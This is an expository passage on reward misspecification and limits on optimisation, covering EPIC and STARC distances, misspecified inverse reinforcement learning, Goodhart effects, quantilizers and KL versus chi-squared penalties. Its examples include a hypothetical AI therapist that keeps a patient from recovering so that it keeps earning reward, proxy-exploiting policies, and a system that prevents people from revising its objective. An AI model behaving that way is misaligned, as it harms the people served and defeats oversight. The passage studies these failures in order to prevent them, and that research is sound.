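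The shaped copy is an example of potential shaping, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described in 1999. A potential Φ assigns a number to each state, and the reward for moving from state s to state s′ changes by γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). Here "tested" has a potential of 100 and the other states have 0. Ordering a test gains 90 points and the next step loses 100, which is 90 after a day's discounting, so the two cancel. If new patients also had a potential of 10, every policy's return would fall by 10 and the ranking would stay the same. Doubling all the rewards wouldn't change the ranking either. A useful distance should therefore be unaffected by shaping and positive rescaling, just as the measures for single decisions had to be unaffected by changes of unit and zero point.

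### EPIC

Gleave and colleagues proposed the first such distance, the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC). Its first step replaces each reward function R with a canonical version that contains no trace of shaping:

C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)]

Here a is the action that leads from s to s′, and the capital letters are actions and states drawn independently at random from distributions the user chooses. A higher potential at s lowers R(s, a, s′) and the average reward for leaving s by the same amount, so subtracting the average removes the effect of that potential. The term with s′ does the same for the next state, and the last term removes any constant.

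The second step calculates the correlation ρ between the two canonical functions over a "coverage distribution", a chosen mix of steps on which to compare them. The distance is

D = √((1 − ρ)/2)

so it is 0 for perfectly correlated functions, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites.

Gleave and colleagues prove that a system that follows the best policy for the learned reward has a regret of at most

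16K‖R‖D/(1 − γ)

where ‖R‖ is the typical size of the intended reward. K measures how well the coverage distribution represents what the systems will do. At any time, neither the best policy for the learned reward nor the best one for the intended reward may take a given step with more than K times the probability that the coverage distribution gives it. If the coverage is spread evenly over ten states and four actions, K may have to be as large as 10² × 4 = 400.

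The bound is weak unless the distance D is very small. The coverage condition alone limits regret to 2√K‖R‖/(1 − γ), because a policy's average reward at any time is at most √K‖R‖. The theorem improves on this only if D is below 1/(8√K). Since K is at least 1, a distance of 0.125 or more never yields a useful guarantee, and with K = 400 the distance must be below about 0.006.

Larger distances may still be informative, and the experiments tested whether they are. In a three-by-three grid, two of the reward functions have the same best policy when every move succeeds. One of them includes a cliff beside the path, so the best policies differ once the agent can slip. Comparing policies trained on each reward function in the grid without slipping would suggest that the two are equivalent, but their EPIC distance is 0.27.

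In a second experiment, a point must travel around a wall in a maze to reach a goal. Gleave and colleagues trained four reward models and added a reward function, Mirage, which they designed to defeat the distance. They then trained policies on each and scored them by the true reward, both in the original maze and in one with the wall moved.

| Reward function | EPIC distance, random behaviour | EPIC distance, random and expert behaviour | True return, original maze | True return, wall moved |
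|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.036 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Inferred from demonstrations (states only) | 0.572 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Inferred from demonstrations (states and actions) | 0.776 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

Even with the wall moved, the two close models produced good policies and the two distant ones did not. This is encouraging, but we can infer little about the distances in between from two good models and two very bad ones.

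Mirage equals the true reward except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it gives a higher reward than at the real goal. Random behaviour seldom reaches that spot and expert behaviour almost never does, so Mirage measured closer to the true reward than any learned model did, but training on it was disastrous. Mixing the two behaviours took the agent around the wall often enough to reveal the problem.

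The rewards inferred from demonstrations failed in a less contrived way. The method trains a policy alongside the reward, and those policies did well, with returns of −5.4 and −5.1. But new policies trained from scratch on the finished rewards failed. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the rewards were reasonable for the steps the original policies took, but not for those a new policy tries.

### STARC, with a distance computed by hand

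Skalse and colleagues define a family of distances called Standardised Reward Comparison (STARC) metrics. Each metric canonicalises the two reward functions, normalises them, and measures the distance between the results.

One way to canonicalise is to fix any policy, work out the value V of each state under that policy, and replace the reward for action a in state s with the expected value of

R(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′)

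where S′ is the state that actually follows. Suppose the fixed policy tosses a coin at each decision. With the intended rewards, a tested patient is then worth (14 + 6)/2 = 10 points. Treating a new patient at once is worth 3, and ordering a test is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, so a new patient is worth 6. Treating at once therefore becomes 3 − 6 = −3 and ordering a test becomes 0 − 6 + 9 = 3. The same calculation for the other steps and models gives the following canonical rewards.

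| Step | Intended | Shaped copy | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat at once | −3 | −3 | −4 | −4 |
| Order a test | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Treat after the test | 4 | 4 | 3 | −3 |
| Send home after the test | −4 | −4 | −3 | 3 |

The normalisation step divides each column by its length, the square root of the sum of its squares, which is √50, or about 7.07, for every column. The measurement step takes the straight-line distance between the normalised columns. Model X differs from the intended rewards by 1 in each row, so its distance is √4/7.07 = 0.28. Model Y's distance is √(1 + 1 + 49 + 49)/7.07 = 1.41. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) halves these distances to put them on a scale from 0 to 1, which gives 0 for the shaped copy, 0.14 for Model X and 0.71 for Model Y.

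Unlike EPIC, a STARC metric also ignores changes that move reward between the possible results of an action without altering the expected reward. For example, if a test has two equally likely results, giving 2 points for either has the same effect on every policy's expected return as giving 4 for one and nothing for the other. Rewards for steps that can never happen make no difference. Together with shaping and positive rescaling, these are all the changes that preserve the ranking of policies, so a STARC distance is zero exactly when two reward functions rank all policies alike.

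### Soundness and completeness

Suppose a system moves from one policy to another that the learned reward rates at least as highly. The move may lose intended return. Let W be the largest possible loss of this kind, divided by the range from the worst to the best intended return. (For policies that are best by each reward, this is the regret as a share of the range, or 1 minus the differential ratio.) Skalse and colleagues call a distance d sound if W ≤ M·d for some constant M, and complete if W ≥ m·d for some positive constant m. The constants must hold for every pair of reward functions in the given environment. They prove that every STARC metric is both:

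m·d ≤ W ≤ M·d

The distance is therefore small exactly when the worst-case loss is small, up to the two constants.

Model X shows why W covers more than the best policies. Its best policy is the intended one, so a system that optimises it fully has no regret. But a policy that treats 51% of new patients at once, and tests and then treats the rest, is worth 7.7 by the intended rewards and 6.2 by Model X. Testing everyone and sending them home is worth 5.4 by the intended rewards and 6.3 by Model X. A half-trained system could switch from the first policy to the second, which would raise its measured return but lower its intended return by 2.3 points. The worst such switch loses about 25% of the range.

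A distance of 0.14 with a worst-case loss of 25% means that the constant M is at least 1.7 for this tiny environment. The theorem shows that some M exists for each environment, but nobody can turn a distance of 0.14 into a percentage loss without knowing how large M is.

The two bounds also make STARC metrics unique up to constant factors. If d₁ and d₂ are both sound and complete, then m₂·d₂ ≤ W ≤ M₁·d₁, so d₂ is at most M₁/m₂ times d₁, and the same holds with the labels swapped. Skalse and colleagues conclude that we should not expect to improve on their metrics substantially. This conclusion concerns what a metric can guarantee, but constant factors matter a good deal in practice, as their experiment shows.

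They generated random environments with 32 states and 4 actions, and compared 223 ways of measuring distance on 49,152 pairs of reward functions. EPIC had a correlation of 0.778 with regret. The STARC metric computed above reached 0.856, and summing absolute values instead of squares, both to normalise and to measure distance, raised this to 0.873. The choice of norm mattered more for EPIC's canonical form, where one other combination of norms reduced the correlation to 0.052.

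Skalse and colleagues also prove that EPIC is neither sound nor complete by their definitions. It isn't complete because it can assign a positive distance to reward functions that rank all policies alike in every environment. It isn't sound because the size of the reward, ‖R‖, can be enormous even when the policies' returns hardly differ. Suppose two reward functions give the same huge rewards to impossible steps, and small but opposite rewards to possible ones. EPIC's canonical form averages over impossible steps too, so the correlation can be close to 1 even though the two functions rank the policies in opposite orders.

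This is consistent with the bound that Gleave and colleagues proved, which grows with ‖R‖. They included impossible steps on purpose, because a step that is impossible in training may become possible after deployment. They also point out that no distance can guarantee a minimum regret in every environment. If the next state is random whatever the system does, all policies earn the same reward and regret is always zero. STARC metrics get their lower bound by fixing the environment in advance.

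### Learning rewards from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from a person's behaviour. For example, an algorithm might infer what the clinic's managers value from a year of their dealings with patients. This requires a behavioural model, an assumption about how people's choices depend on their rewards. In one common model, Boltzmann rationality, the probability of an action is proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is the action's long-run value and β describes how consistently the person picks better actions.

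Skalse and Abate use the halved STARC distance to study how far the inferred reward can be from the true reward when the behavioural model is wrong.

| Wrong assumption | Smallest error anyone can guarantee (scale from 0 to 1) |
|---|---|
| How consistently the person picks better actions | 0 |
| The discount rate, by any amount | 0.5 or more |
| How likely each action is to lead to each outcome, by any amount | 0.5 or more |
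| Behaviour that departs slightly, in any way, from the model's prediction | 1 |

The first mistake is harmless because doubling β affects behaviour in the same way as doubling all the rewards, which changes no ranking. A wrong discount rate is not harmless, as the clinic example shows. A manager who discounts at 0.9 would behave identically under the intended rewards and under a copy with a potential of −100 for tested patients. In the copy, ordering a test loses 90 points, treating afterwards earns 114 and sending the patient home earns 106.

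An algorithm that wrongly assumes a rate of 0.8 therefore receives the same data in both cases and returns the same answer. At 0.8, however, testing and then treating beats treating at once by 11.2 to 3 under the intended rewards, but loses by 1.2 to 3 under the copy. Two copies with very large potentials of opposite sign would rank policies in nearly opposite orders, at a distance close to 1, so no single answer can be much closer than 0.5 to both. Skalse and Abate describe rewards 0.5 apart as nearly unrelated. By their formula, unrelated rewards are 0.71 apart, but 0.5 is still a very large error.

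Mistakes about the environment work in a similar way. Skalse and Abate describe a grid in which a step to the right slips diagonally up or down two times out of three. One reward function might give 1 point for any rightward move, and another might subtract 1 point for a move straight to the right and give 2 for a diagonal one. Both average 1 point per attempt to move right in this grid, but if moves never slip, the second penalises going right while the first still rewards it.

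The errors in the table are worst cases for learning rewards from behaviour, and they depend on peculiar reward functions. With a potential of 5 instead of −100, the mistaken discount rate would shift the value of ordering a test by only half a point. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that ruling out strange candidates might avoid some of their negative results, as long as the true reward isn't ruled out too. Fixing the overall size of the rewards isn't enough when behaviour departs slightly from the model, because nearly all of that size can come from shaping, which has no effect on behaviour.

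The assumptions are certainly wrong to some degree. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Skalse and Abate note that most algorithms assume exponential discounting, although behavioural research suggests that people discount hyperbolically, with a rate that falls as the delay grows. They also cite experiments in which Chan and colleagues found that wrong behavioural models can cause large errors but that better models reduce them. The theorems allow for such improvement, but they also mean that a nearly correct model doesn't guarantee a small error.

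### What it takes to use these distances

A STARC metric depends on the environment's dynamics. Skalse and colleagues don't regard this as a serious limitation, because samples from the environment are enough to estimate the metric, and anyone worried about deployment can collect them in the deployment environment. That works for a maze with a movable wall, but it helps less when a system's actions might lead to situations nobody has seen, where a wrong objective is most dangerous.

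Estimating these distances from samples adds error. For a simulated robot arm, Skalse and colleagues estimated the distance between a reward function and a shaped copy of it as 0.90, on a scale that runs to 2, when the true distance is 0. Their estimates were 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the exact opposite of the original. The estimates ranked the reward functions correctly but were too inaccurate to certify that one was safe.

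Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, also object to the amount of computation STARC metrics need. Comparing rewards directly was supposed to avoid the heavy computation of training policies, but calculating state values for a STARC metric can take comparable effort. The calculation does, however, evaluate only one fixed policy and doesn't search for the best one. They criticize EPIC for needing rewards for most of the possible steps. A ten-by-ten grid has at least 10,000 combinations of state, action and next state, but an agent that moves one square at a time can experience fewer than 400. They propose a distance with extra averaging terms, designed to be less sensitive to the missing steps. In their tests, it was better than earlier distances at identifying rewards from the same agent as similar and rewards from different agents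 as different.

Published distances for learned rewards are often large. *Subtask-Aware Visual Reward Learning from Segmented Demonstrations* (2025) reports EPIC distances of 0.47 to 0.54 from hand-written rewards on four simulated robot tasks, compared with 0.56 to 0.71 for three other methods. Its method improves on rewards that are close to unrelated to the hand-written ones, but all of these distances are far above 0.125, so the regret bound guarantees nothing. *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2026) likewise uses a fall in EPIC distance as evidence that fine-tuning improved reward models that judge images.

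A smaller distance doesn't always mean a better policy. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) examines methods that repeatedly revise a reward function to train better policies. The revisions improved the policies without bringing the rewards closer to the benchmark's own reward. The rank correlation between EPIC distance and benchmark score was −0.08 across one set of robot tasks and +0.08 across another, though it reached −0.4 and +0.4 on single tasks. This may be partly because the coverage came only from competent policies, the kind of narrow sample on which Mirage looked perfect. EPIC also puts no lower limit on regret, so a distant reward function can still train an excellent policy.

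All of these comparisons used a reference reward. The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends distance metrics for data sets that contain the true rewards, which the clinic doesn't have. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing learned models with one another instead, arguing that a large cluster of similar models, trained with different methods or data, is more likely to be correct. That is reasonable if the models' mistakes are independent, but models that all learned from managers who overlook staff exhaustion could be very similar and all be wrong.

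## When small errors cause large losses, and how limiting optimisation helps

The 2ε bound requires a limit on every error. A small average error isn't enough, because a system that maximises Û doesn't pick an average option.

Suppose the clinic's system can choose among 10,000 schedules, and Û is exactly right about 9,999 of them. Their values average 60 points, with a standard deviation of 10, and the best is worth 98. The remaining schedule, the one full of invented patients, is worth 0 points, but Û gives it 150.

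The average error is only 150/10,000 = 0.015 points, and the correlation between U and Û is 0.989. If the managers check 500 schedules at random, they have a 95% chance of missing the bad one. But the system always picks it because it has the highest learned value, and the clinic loses all 98 points.

Regret is at most the sum of the errors at the best option and the chosen option, so with N options and an average error of m, it is at most N × m, which is 150 points here. This guarantee weakens as the number of options grows, and a language model has a practically endless number of possible answers.

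### Rewarding the means as well as the end

The schedule of invented patients is an arbitrary error, but some errors follow from how people judge progress. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, study learned rewards that mix terminal goals, which people want for their own sake, with instrumental goals, which they want only as a means. Their environment has three states:

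- The common state has a reward of 0. A system that tries to move on succeeds with a small probability p at each step.
- The instrumental goal has a reward of −1. The system can stay there or move to the terminal goal.
- The terminal goal has a large reward M. The system then returns to the common state.

The best policy always moves on and earns an average of p(M − 1)/(1 + 2p) per step. The worst stays at the instrumental goal and earns −1 per step.

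Let V be the long-run value of each state under the best policy. A learned reward conflates means and ends to degree β if it equals (1 − β)U + βV after a change of unit and zero point. The table uses p = 0.02, M = 1,000 and β = 0.1, and sets V to zero at the common state.

| State | Intended reward | Long-run value V | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | 960.6 | 95.2 |
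| Terminal goal | 1,000 | 980.8 | 998.1 |

The instrumental goal has a high value because the terminal goal is one step away. Moving on every time earns 19.2 per step by the intended reward and 21.0 by the learned one. Staying at the instrumental goal earns 95.2 per step by the learned reward, so the system stays there and gets the worst possible result by the intended reward.

With these numbers, the system still follows the best policy and loses nothing at β = 0.02, but it loses everything at β = 0.022. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed degree of conflation, however slight, has this effect if M is large enough and p is small enough. Their proof uses the conditions p < β/3 and M > 9/β², which are stricter than this example requires.

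This doesn't contradict the 2ε bound. At β = 0.022 the largest error is about 21 points, so the bound allows a loss of about 42 per step, and the actual loss is 20.2. An error of 21 is small compared with a reward of 1,000, but the system can collect that reward so rarely that even the best policy averages only 19.2.

The system's ability to collect the mistaken reward repeatedly also matters. Conflation adds a bonus at every step the system spends in a promising state, whereas the bonuses in potential shaping cancel out. According to Marklund and colleagues, an environment is vulnerable if the system can't often visit its high-reward states but can often visit states with a high value and a reward well below average.

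Conflation can easily happen by accident. When someone compares two short clips of behaviour, she is likely to prefer the one that ends in a promising position. If she compares single steps this way, and the training method assumes that she judges only the rewards within the clip, the method learns V itself, given enough data. In the three-state environment, the system then stays at the instrumental goal even if M is only slightly more than 1.

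In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the player climbs a ladder on the way to a key. Van Roy (2025), in *Reward Learning*, describes an agent that was trained on a reward learned from human choices and stopped at the top of the ladder. A possible remedy Van Roy describes is to model each choice as depending on both the rewards in a clip and the value of its final state, and to learn the reward and value functions separately.

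Marklund and colleagues also describe a hypothetical AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. It repeatedly persuades a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute but never moves on to longer periods, because a cured patient would leave and earn it no further reward. They acknowledge that real learned rewards are unlikely to fit their definition of conflation exactly. The theorem covers only the three-state environment, but it does show that rewarding progress is not always a safe approximation.

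### Leaving out part of what matters

A learned objective can also be right about everything it includes but leave something out. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with several attributes, where people want more of each. Resources are limited, and Û depends on only some of the attributes.

Their example is a recommender system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. U is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Û counts only revenue and engagement. Suppose these two start at 2 each and the others at about 6.8 each, so U is 17.6. As the system shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, U rises to 20, when all four attributes equal 5. It then falls to 14.1, when revenue and engagement are 7.1 each and diversity and well-being are zero.

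This loss is moderate, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that it can be arbitrarily large under two conditions. First, a large enough change to the world in any direction must be either impossible or bad. (Formally, for every level u, the set of feasible states with a utility of at least u is compact.) Second, some omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Optimising any continuous, increasing proxy that omits this attribute then eventually pushes true utility down to any chosen level.

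Diminishing returns are enough to satisfy the first condition, provided that utility and resource use are both sums over the attributes and each extra unit of an attribute uses at least some minimum amount of resources. Diminishing returns here means that the utility gained per unit of resources never rises as an attribute grows, and tends to zero.

Suppose the clinic cares about speed w and staff rest r, both measured relative to a balanced schedule, and can gain a unit of speed by giving up a unit of rest. Let U = 20 − 10(2^−w + 2^−r), which meets these requirements, and let Û count only speed.

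| Speed | Rest | Intended value U |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2 | −22.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −2 | −22.5 |
| 5 | −5 | −300 |
| 10 | −10 | −10,220 |

Faster appointments help at first, but each further unit of speed adds less and each lost unit of rest does more harm. If labour law prevents rest from falling below −2, the clinic can't end up worse than −22.5. The recommender has a similar lower limit. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell present the recommender as an instance of their theorem, but its constraint violates the theorem's conditions below zero, where a further fall in an attribute would use up resources instead of freeing them.

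One remedy is for the system to hold every omitted attribute constant. Any gain in a suitable proxy is then a real gain, but it is hard to hold an attribute constant if nobody has listed it. Another is for people to revise the proxy regularly so that it covers the attributes that currently matter most per unit of resources. This guarantees improvement if the system wastes no resources, changes the world slowly relative to how often people revise the proxy, and does not prevent them from revising it. If the system is free to waste resources, the best guarantee comes from switching it off immediately.

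### When harder optimisation helps, stops helping or harms

Some errors do much less damage under heavy optimisation than these. How much they do depends partly on how often very large errors occur.

Suppose the intended values of the options follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The system picks at random among the options whose learned value is at least t, so raising t means optimising harder. We can compare two learned objectives whose errors don't depend on the intended value:

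- With light-tailed errors, every option has an error, which follows the same bell curve as the intended values.
- With heavy-tailed errors, Û is exactly right for 99% of options. It overrates the rest by at least 1, and for these the chance that it overrates by more than x is 1/x².

| Threshold t | Average intended value, light-tailed errors | Average intended value, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
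| 2 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 5.1 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.02 |

The heavy-tailed objective has an average error of 0.02, compared with 0.8 for the other, and it gives better results under mild optimisation. But at t = 10, Û badly overrates almost every option that qualifies, and the intended value is nearly back to that of a random choice.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this pattern is general. An error is heavy-tailed if the chance of it exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. If the error is independent of the intended value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average intended value returns to where it started as t grows. If the error's tail shrinks faster than any exponential, as a bell curve's does, and intended values have no upper limit, the average intended value grows without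 limit.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) calls Goodhart's law weak when further optimisation is useless for the true goal and strong when it is harmful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) adds a benign form, in which the correlation between learned and intended values disappears among the top options while the intended value keeps rising. The light-tailed objective in the table is an example. There, a clinic might stop optimising too early if it noticed only that Û no longer ranked its best schedules correctly.

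Majka and El-Mhamdi also drop the assumption that errors are independent of the goal. If both follow bell curves, the average intended value at a high threshold t is approximately

t × (v + c)/(v + w + 2c)

where v is the variance of the intended value, w is the variance of the error and c is their covariance. They assume that v is greater than w and conclude that dependence doesn't change the kind of effect. That assumption is essential, because it ensures that v + c is positive. With v = 1, w = 4 and c = −1.5, the formula gives −t/4, so harder optimisation makes things steadily worse even though both tails are light.

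In the heavy-tailed example, the worst options tend to have the largest errors. Intended values cannot be negative and average 1. If the chance that the error exceeds x is 1/x², the average intended value at a high threshold t is about 1/t², or 0.0001 at t = 100. With a lighter tail of 1/x³, it is about 0.000001 at the same threshold, so a lighter tail is not always safer.

Kwa and colleagues give a simpler counterexample, in which the errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. Û has no error for very good and very bad options, but its errors for mediocre ones have a standard deviation of 2. Only mediocre options get extreme scores, so the average intended value again returns to zero.

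Whether real reward models have heavy tails is partly an empirical question. Kwa and colleagues examined two open models, whose scores looked light-tailed except for an ambiguous result for one model on random text. Yet researchers have measured over-optimisation in language models, where intended quality falls as training against a reward model continues. Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors that depend on quality cause this. The clinic therefore can't judge from the tail of the scores whether it is safe to optimise harder.

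### Choosing at random from the top

Limiting optimisation can make it useful again to know that the average error is small. MIRI, a research institute that studies AI risk, announced one such method, the quantilizer, in *New paper* (2015). Jessica Taylor invented it to be a safer alternative to maximising an objective that leaves out some of what people care about.

A quantilizer needs a reference policy, such as the behaviour of human schedulers. It takes the options that the reference policy might choose, ranks them by learned value, keeps the top fraction q, and picks from these with the same relative probabilities as the reference policy. Let B(x) be the probability that the reference policy chooses option x, Q(x) the probability that the quantilizer does, and c(x) any non-negative cost.

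1. If x is outside the top fraction, Q(x) is 0. If it is inside, Q(x) is B(x)/q, because the probabilities in the top fraction add up to q and must now add up to 1. (An option on the boundary may count only in part.) So Q(x) is never more than B(x)/q.
2. Multiplying by c(x), which is not negative, gives Q(x)c(x) ≤ B(x)c(x)/q.
3. Adding this up over all options shows that the quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/q times that of the reference policy.

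With q = 0.01, an expected cost of 0.001 under the reference policy can become at most 0.1.

The proof holds even if nobody knows which options are costly. If the cost is the amount by which Û overrates an option, the quantilizer's expected intended value is at least its expected learned value minus 1/q times the average overrating. For the 10,000 schedules, with a uniformly random reference policy and q = 0.01, the deduction is 0.015/0.01 = 1.5 points. The quantilizer picks the schedule with invented patients 1% of the time and otherwise picks a schedule worth about 87 on average. Its expected intended value is about 86, compared with 0 for the maximiser and 60 for a random choice.

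A smaller q selects better ordinary schedules but also increases the risk. With q = 0.001 the expected value is about 84, and with q = 0.0001 the quantilizer has become a maximiser and gets nothing.

The LessWrong post *when to use quantilization* notes that quantilizers give the best guaranteed value in Taylor's original setting, where the unstated part of the objective can only be a cost. If we know only the reference policy's expected cost, all of that cost might come from the options whose probability the system has increased by the largest factor, so the worst case depends only on that factor. For a given limit on the factor, a system gets the highest learned value by increasing the probability of the options with the highest learned value up to the limit and never choosing the rest, which is what a quantilizer does.

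The guarantee does not hold if hidden benefits can offset hidden costs. Suppose half of the human schedulers' choices have a hidden benefit of 10 points and the other half have a hidden cost of 10 points. The average hidden cost is zero, but the top 1% of choices by Û might all be harmful. The bound then holds only if we count the harms alone. These average 5 points across all choices, so the bound allows an average harm of up to 500 points in the top 1%.

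Repeated decisions are another difficulty. If a harm requires a particular sequence of three actions, and the system quantilizes each action separately with q = 0.01, that sequence can become a million (100³) times as likely. Applying q once to whole sequences limits the factor to 100, but gives the system less freedom at each step.

### Why the choice of divergence matters

Developers who fine-tune language models usually limit the average departure from the reference policy (the model before optimisation) rather than the largest departure. They do this by penalising the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If P is the new policy and B is the reference policy, the KL divergence is the average of log(P(x)/B(x)) over the new policy's choices x. The chi-squared divergence is the average of P(x)/B(x) − 1 over the same choices.

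Suppose a failure has a one-in-a-million chance under the reference policy and a 1% chance under the new one. Its probability has risen by a factor of 10,000, but the KL divergence is only 0.08, because it averages the logarithms of such factors. The logarithm of 10,000 is 9.2, and the failure has a weight of just 1% in the average. The chi-squared divergence is 100.

A quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a KL divergence of 4.6 and a chi-squared divergence of 99. The table shows how likely the failure could become if a system could diverge by the same amount in any way.

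| Limit | Highest chance of the failure | What guarantees a limit on any cost |
|---|---|---|
| No probability rises more than 100-fold | 0.01% | A finite average cost under the reference policy |
| Chi-squared divergence of at most 99 | 1% | A finite variance of the cost under the reference policy |
| KL divergence of at most 4.6 | 38% | A light-tailed cost under the reference policy |

The last row is consistent with two theorems by Kwa and colleagues. If the reference policy's reward is light-tailed, a limit on KL divergence also limits the average reward that a new policy can reach. If the reward is heavy-tailed, some policy has an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence. Such a policy only has to choose extremely high-scoring outputs slightly more often than the reference policy does. If those scores come from errors in Û, the policy can have a very high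 average reward while its intended value is no better than the reference policy's.

These policies exist, but training might not find them. Kwa and colleagues searched for token sequences to which one reward model gave very high scores. Using the highest-scoring sequence 1% of the time would have required about 13 units of KL divergence and raised the average score by less than 0.03. A developer could also cap the reward so that no error can be enormous, but the cap may introduce another error. For example, a stock-trading system with capped rewards would get the same reward for a huge loss as for an even larger one.

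Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, connect the chi-squared divergence to an average measure of error. They assume that learned and intended rewards have a correlation of r over the situations and actions that arise under the reference policy. With returns expressed per step, they prove that

improvement in intended return ≥ (1/r) × [improvement in learned return − √((1 − r²)χ²)]

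Both improvements are relative to the reference policy, in standard deviations of the corresponding reward under that policy, and χ² is the chi-squared divergence.

We can test this on the 10,000 schedules, where r is 0.989. A system that always picks the invented patients has a chi-squared divergence of 9,999. Its learned value is 9.0 standard deviations above a random choice, but the square-root term is 14.9, so the theorem allows intended value to fall by up to 6.0 standard deviations, which matches the actual fall. For the quantilizer with q = 0.01, the theorem guarantees an improvement of at least 12 points over a random choice, and the actual improvement is about 26.

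For systems that act over many steps, the choice of which probabilities the limit compares also matters. The usual penalty compares the actions two policies would take in the same situation. Laidlaw and colleagues compare how often each policy reaches a given situation and takes a given action there, a quantity they call the occupancy measure. In their simulation of diabetes care, the learned reward includes the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin each time hardly differs from the reference policy at any single step, yet patients end up with glucose levels far outside the healthy range.

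They compared both kinds of limit in several simulated tasks. The table shows intended reward, where higher is better. The traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Training | Traffic control | Pandemic policy | Glucose control | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| Learned reward, no limit | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| KL limit on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
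| Chi-squared limit on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 |
| Intended reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | not tested |

Without a limit, every system did far worse than its reference policy. The advantage in the fourth row seems to come mostly from comparing occupancy, and less from replacing KL with chi-squared. In glucose control, for instance, a KL limit on occupancy reached −48.9. The language model gives a single answer and stops, so limiting its actions is equivalent to limiting its occupancy. The gap between its results of 16.81 and 16.94 is smaller than the variation between runs with the KL limit.

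These results also use the best strength for each penalty, chosen by intended reward. A developer who can't measure intended reward can't choose the strength this way, although Laidlaw and colleagues found that occupancy and chi-squared limits worked over a wider range of strengths.

### What the limits cost and what they assume

Staying close to a reference policy means giving up some of the possible improvement. In the simulations, the chi-squared limit on occupancy kept 84% of the available improvement over the reference policy in traffic control and 86% in glucose control, but only 11% in pandemic policy. The theorem of Laidlaw and colleagues lets a developer check whether the guaranteed value is above the reference policy's, but it doesn't ensure that it will be.

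None of these limits lets the system do something that the reference policy would never do. If the clinic's human schedulers have never tried evening sessions, a quantilizer based on their behaviour can't propose them, however good they would be. A quantilizer based on random schedules could propose evening sessions, but it could also propose many schedules that no human would consider.

The reference policy must also be safe already, and the harder the system optimises, the safer that policy must be. Its failures have to be much rarer than q. If human schedulers make a dangerous choice 1% of the time and those choices score highest under Û, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 makes only dangerous choices.

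The clinic may find it hard to show that its human schedulers are safe enough. Suppose it uses q = 0.01 and wants the chance of a disaster to stay below 0.1% per decision. The chance under the human schedulers must then be below one in 100,000. To be 95% confident of that from experience alone, the clinic would need records of about 300,000 of their decisions with no disasters, made under the same conditions the system will work in.

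## Worst-case ratios when the objective is learned from comparisons

So far the clinic's managers have acted as a single judge with one intended objective. A language model usually learns from many people, who each pick the answer they prefer from a pair. These choices don't show how strong each preference is, so even an unlimited number of them may not reveal which answer is best on average.

*Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple example. Half of a group prefers option a and half prefers option b, so a method that uses only these preferences can't determine which is better. Suppose it picks a. The people who prefer a may value both options at about 1/2, while the others value b at 1 and a at 0. The average utility is then about 1/4 for a and 3/4 for b, so the group gets about a third of the utility it would have had with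 b.

Distortion is the worst-case ratio between the best achievable average utility and the average utility a method reaches. Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein introduced it in 2006 to study voting. Like l/u, it guarantees a share of the best value, but here the loss comes from missing information.

Distortion is useful only if utilities are bounded, because a losing option's supporters could otherwise value it at any amount. The usual normalisation makes each voter's utilities add up to 1. Suppose there are ten options and the one with the most first-choice votes wins. At least a tenth of the voters ranked the winner first, and each of them values it at 1/10 or more. Its average utility is therefore at least 1/100, and no option can average more than 1, so the distortion is at most 100. With m options the limit is m², and no rule that always picks a single winner can guarantee a distortion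 lower than some constant times m².

### A model in which choices are noisy

These bounds assume that people always choose the option they value more. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, assume instead that people sometimes choose the option they value less, and do so more often when the two are close. Each user's utilities u lie between 0 and 1, and she picks x over y with probability

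1/(1 + e^(−β(u(x) − u(y))))

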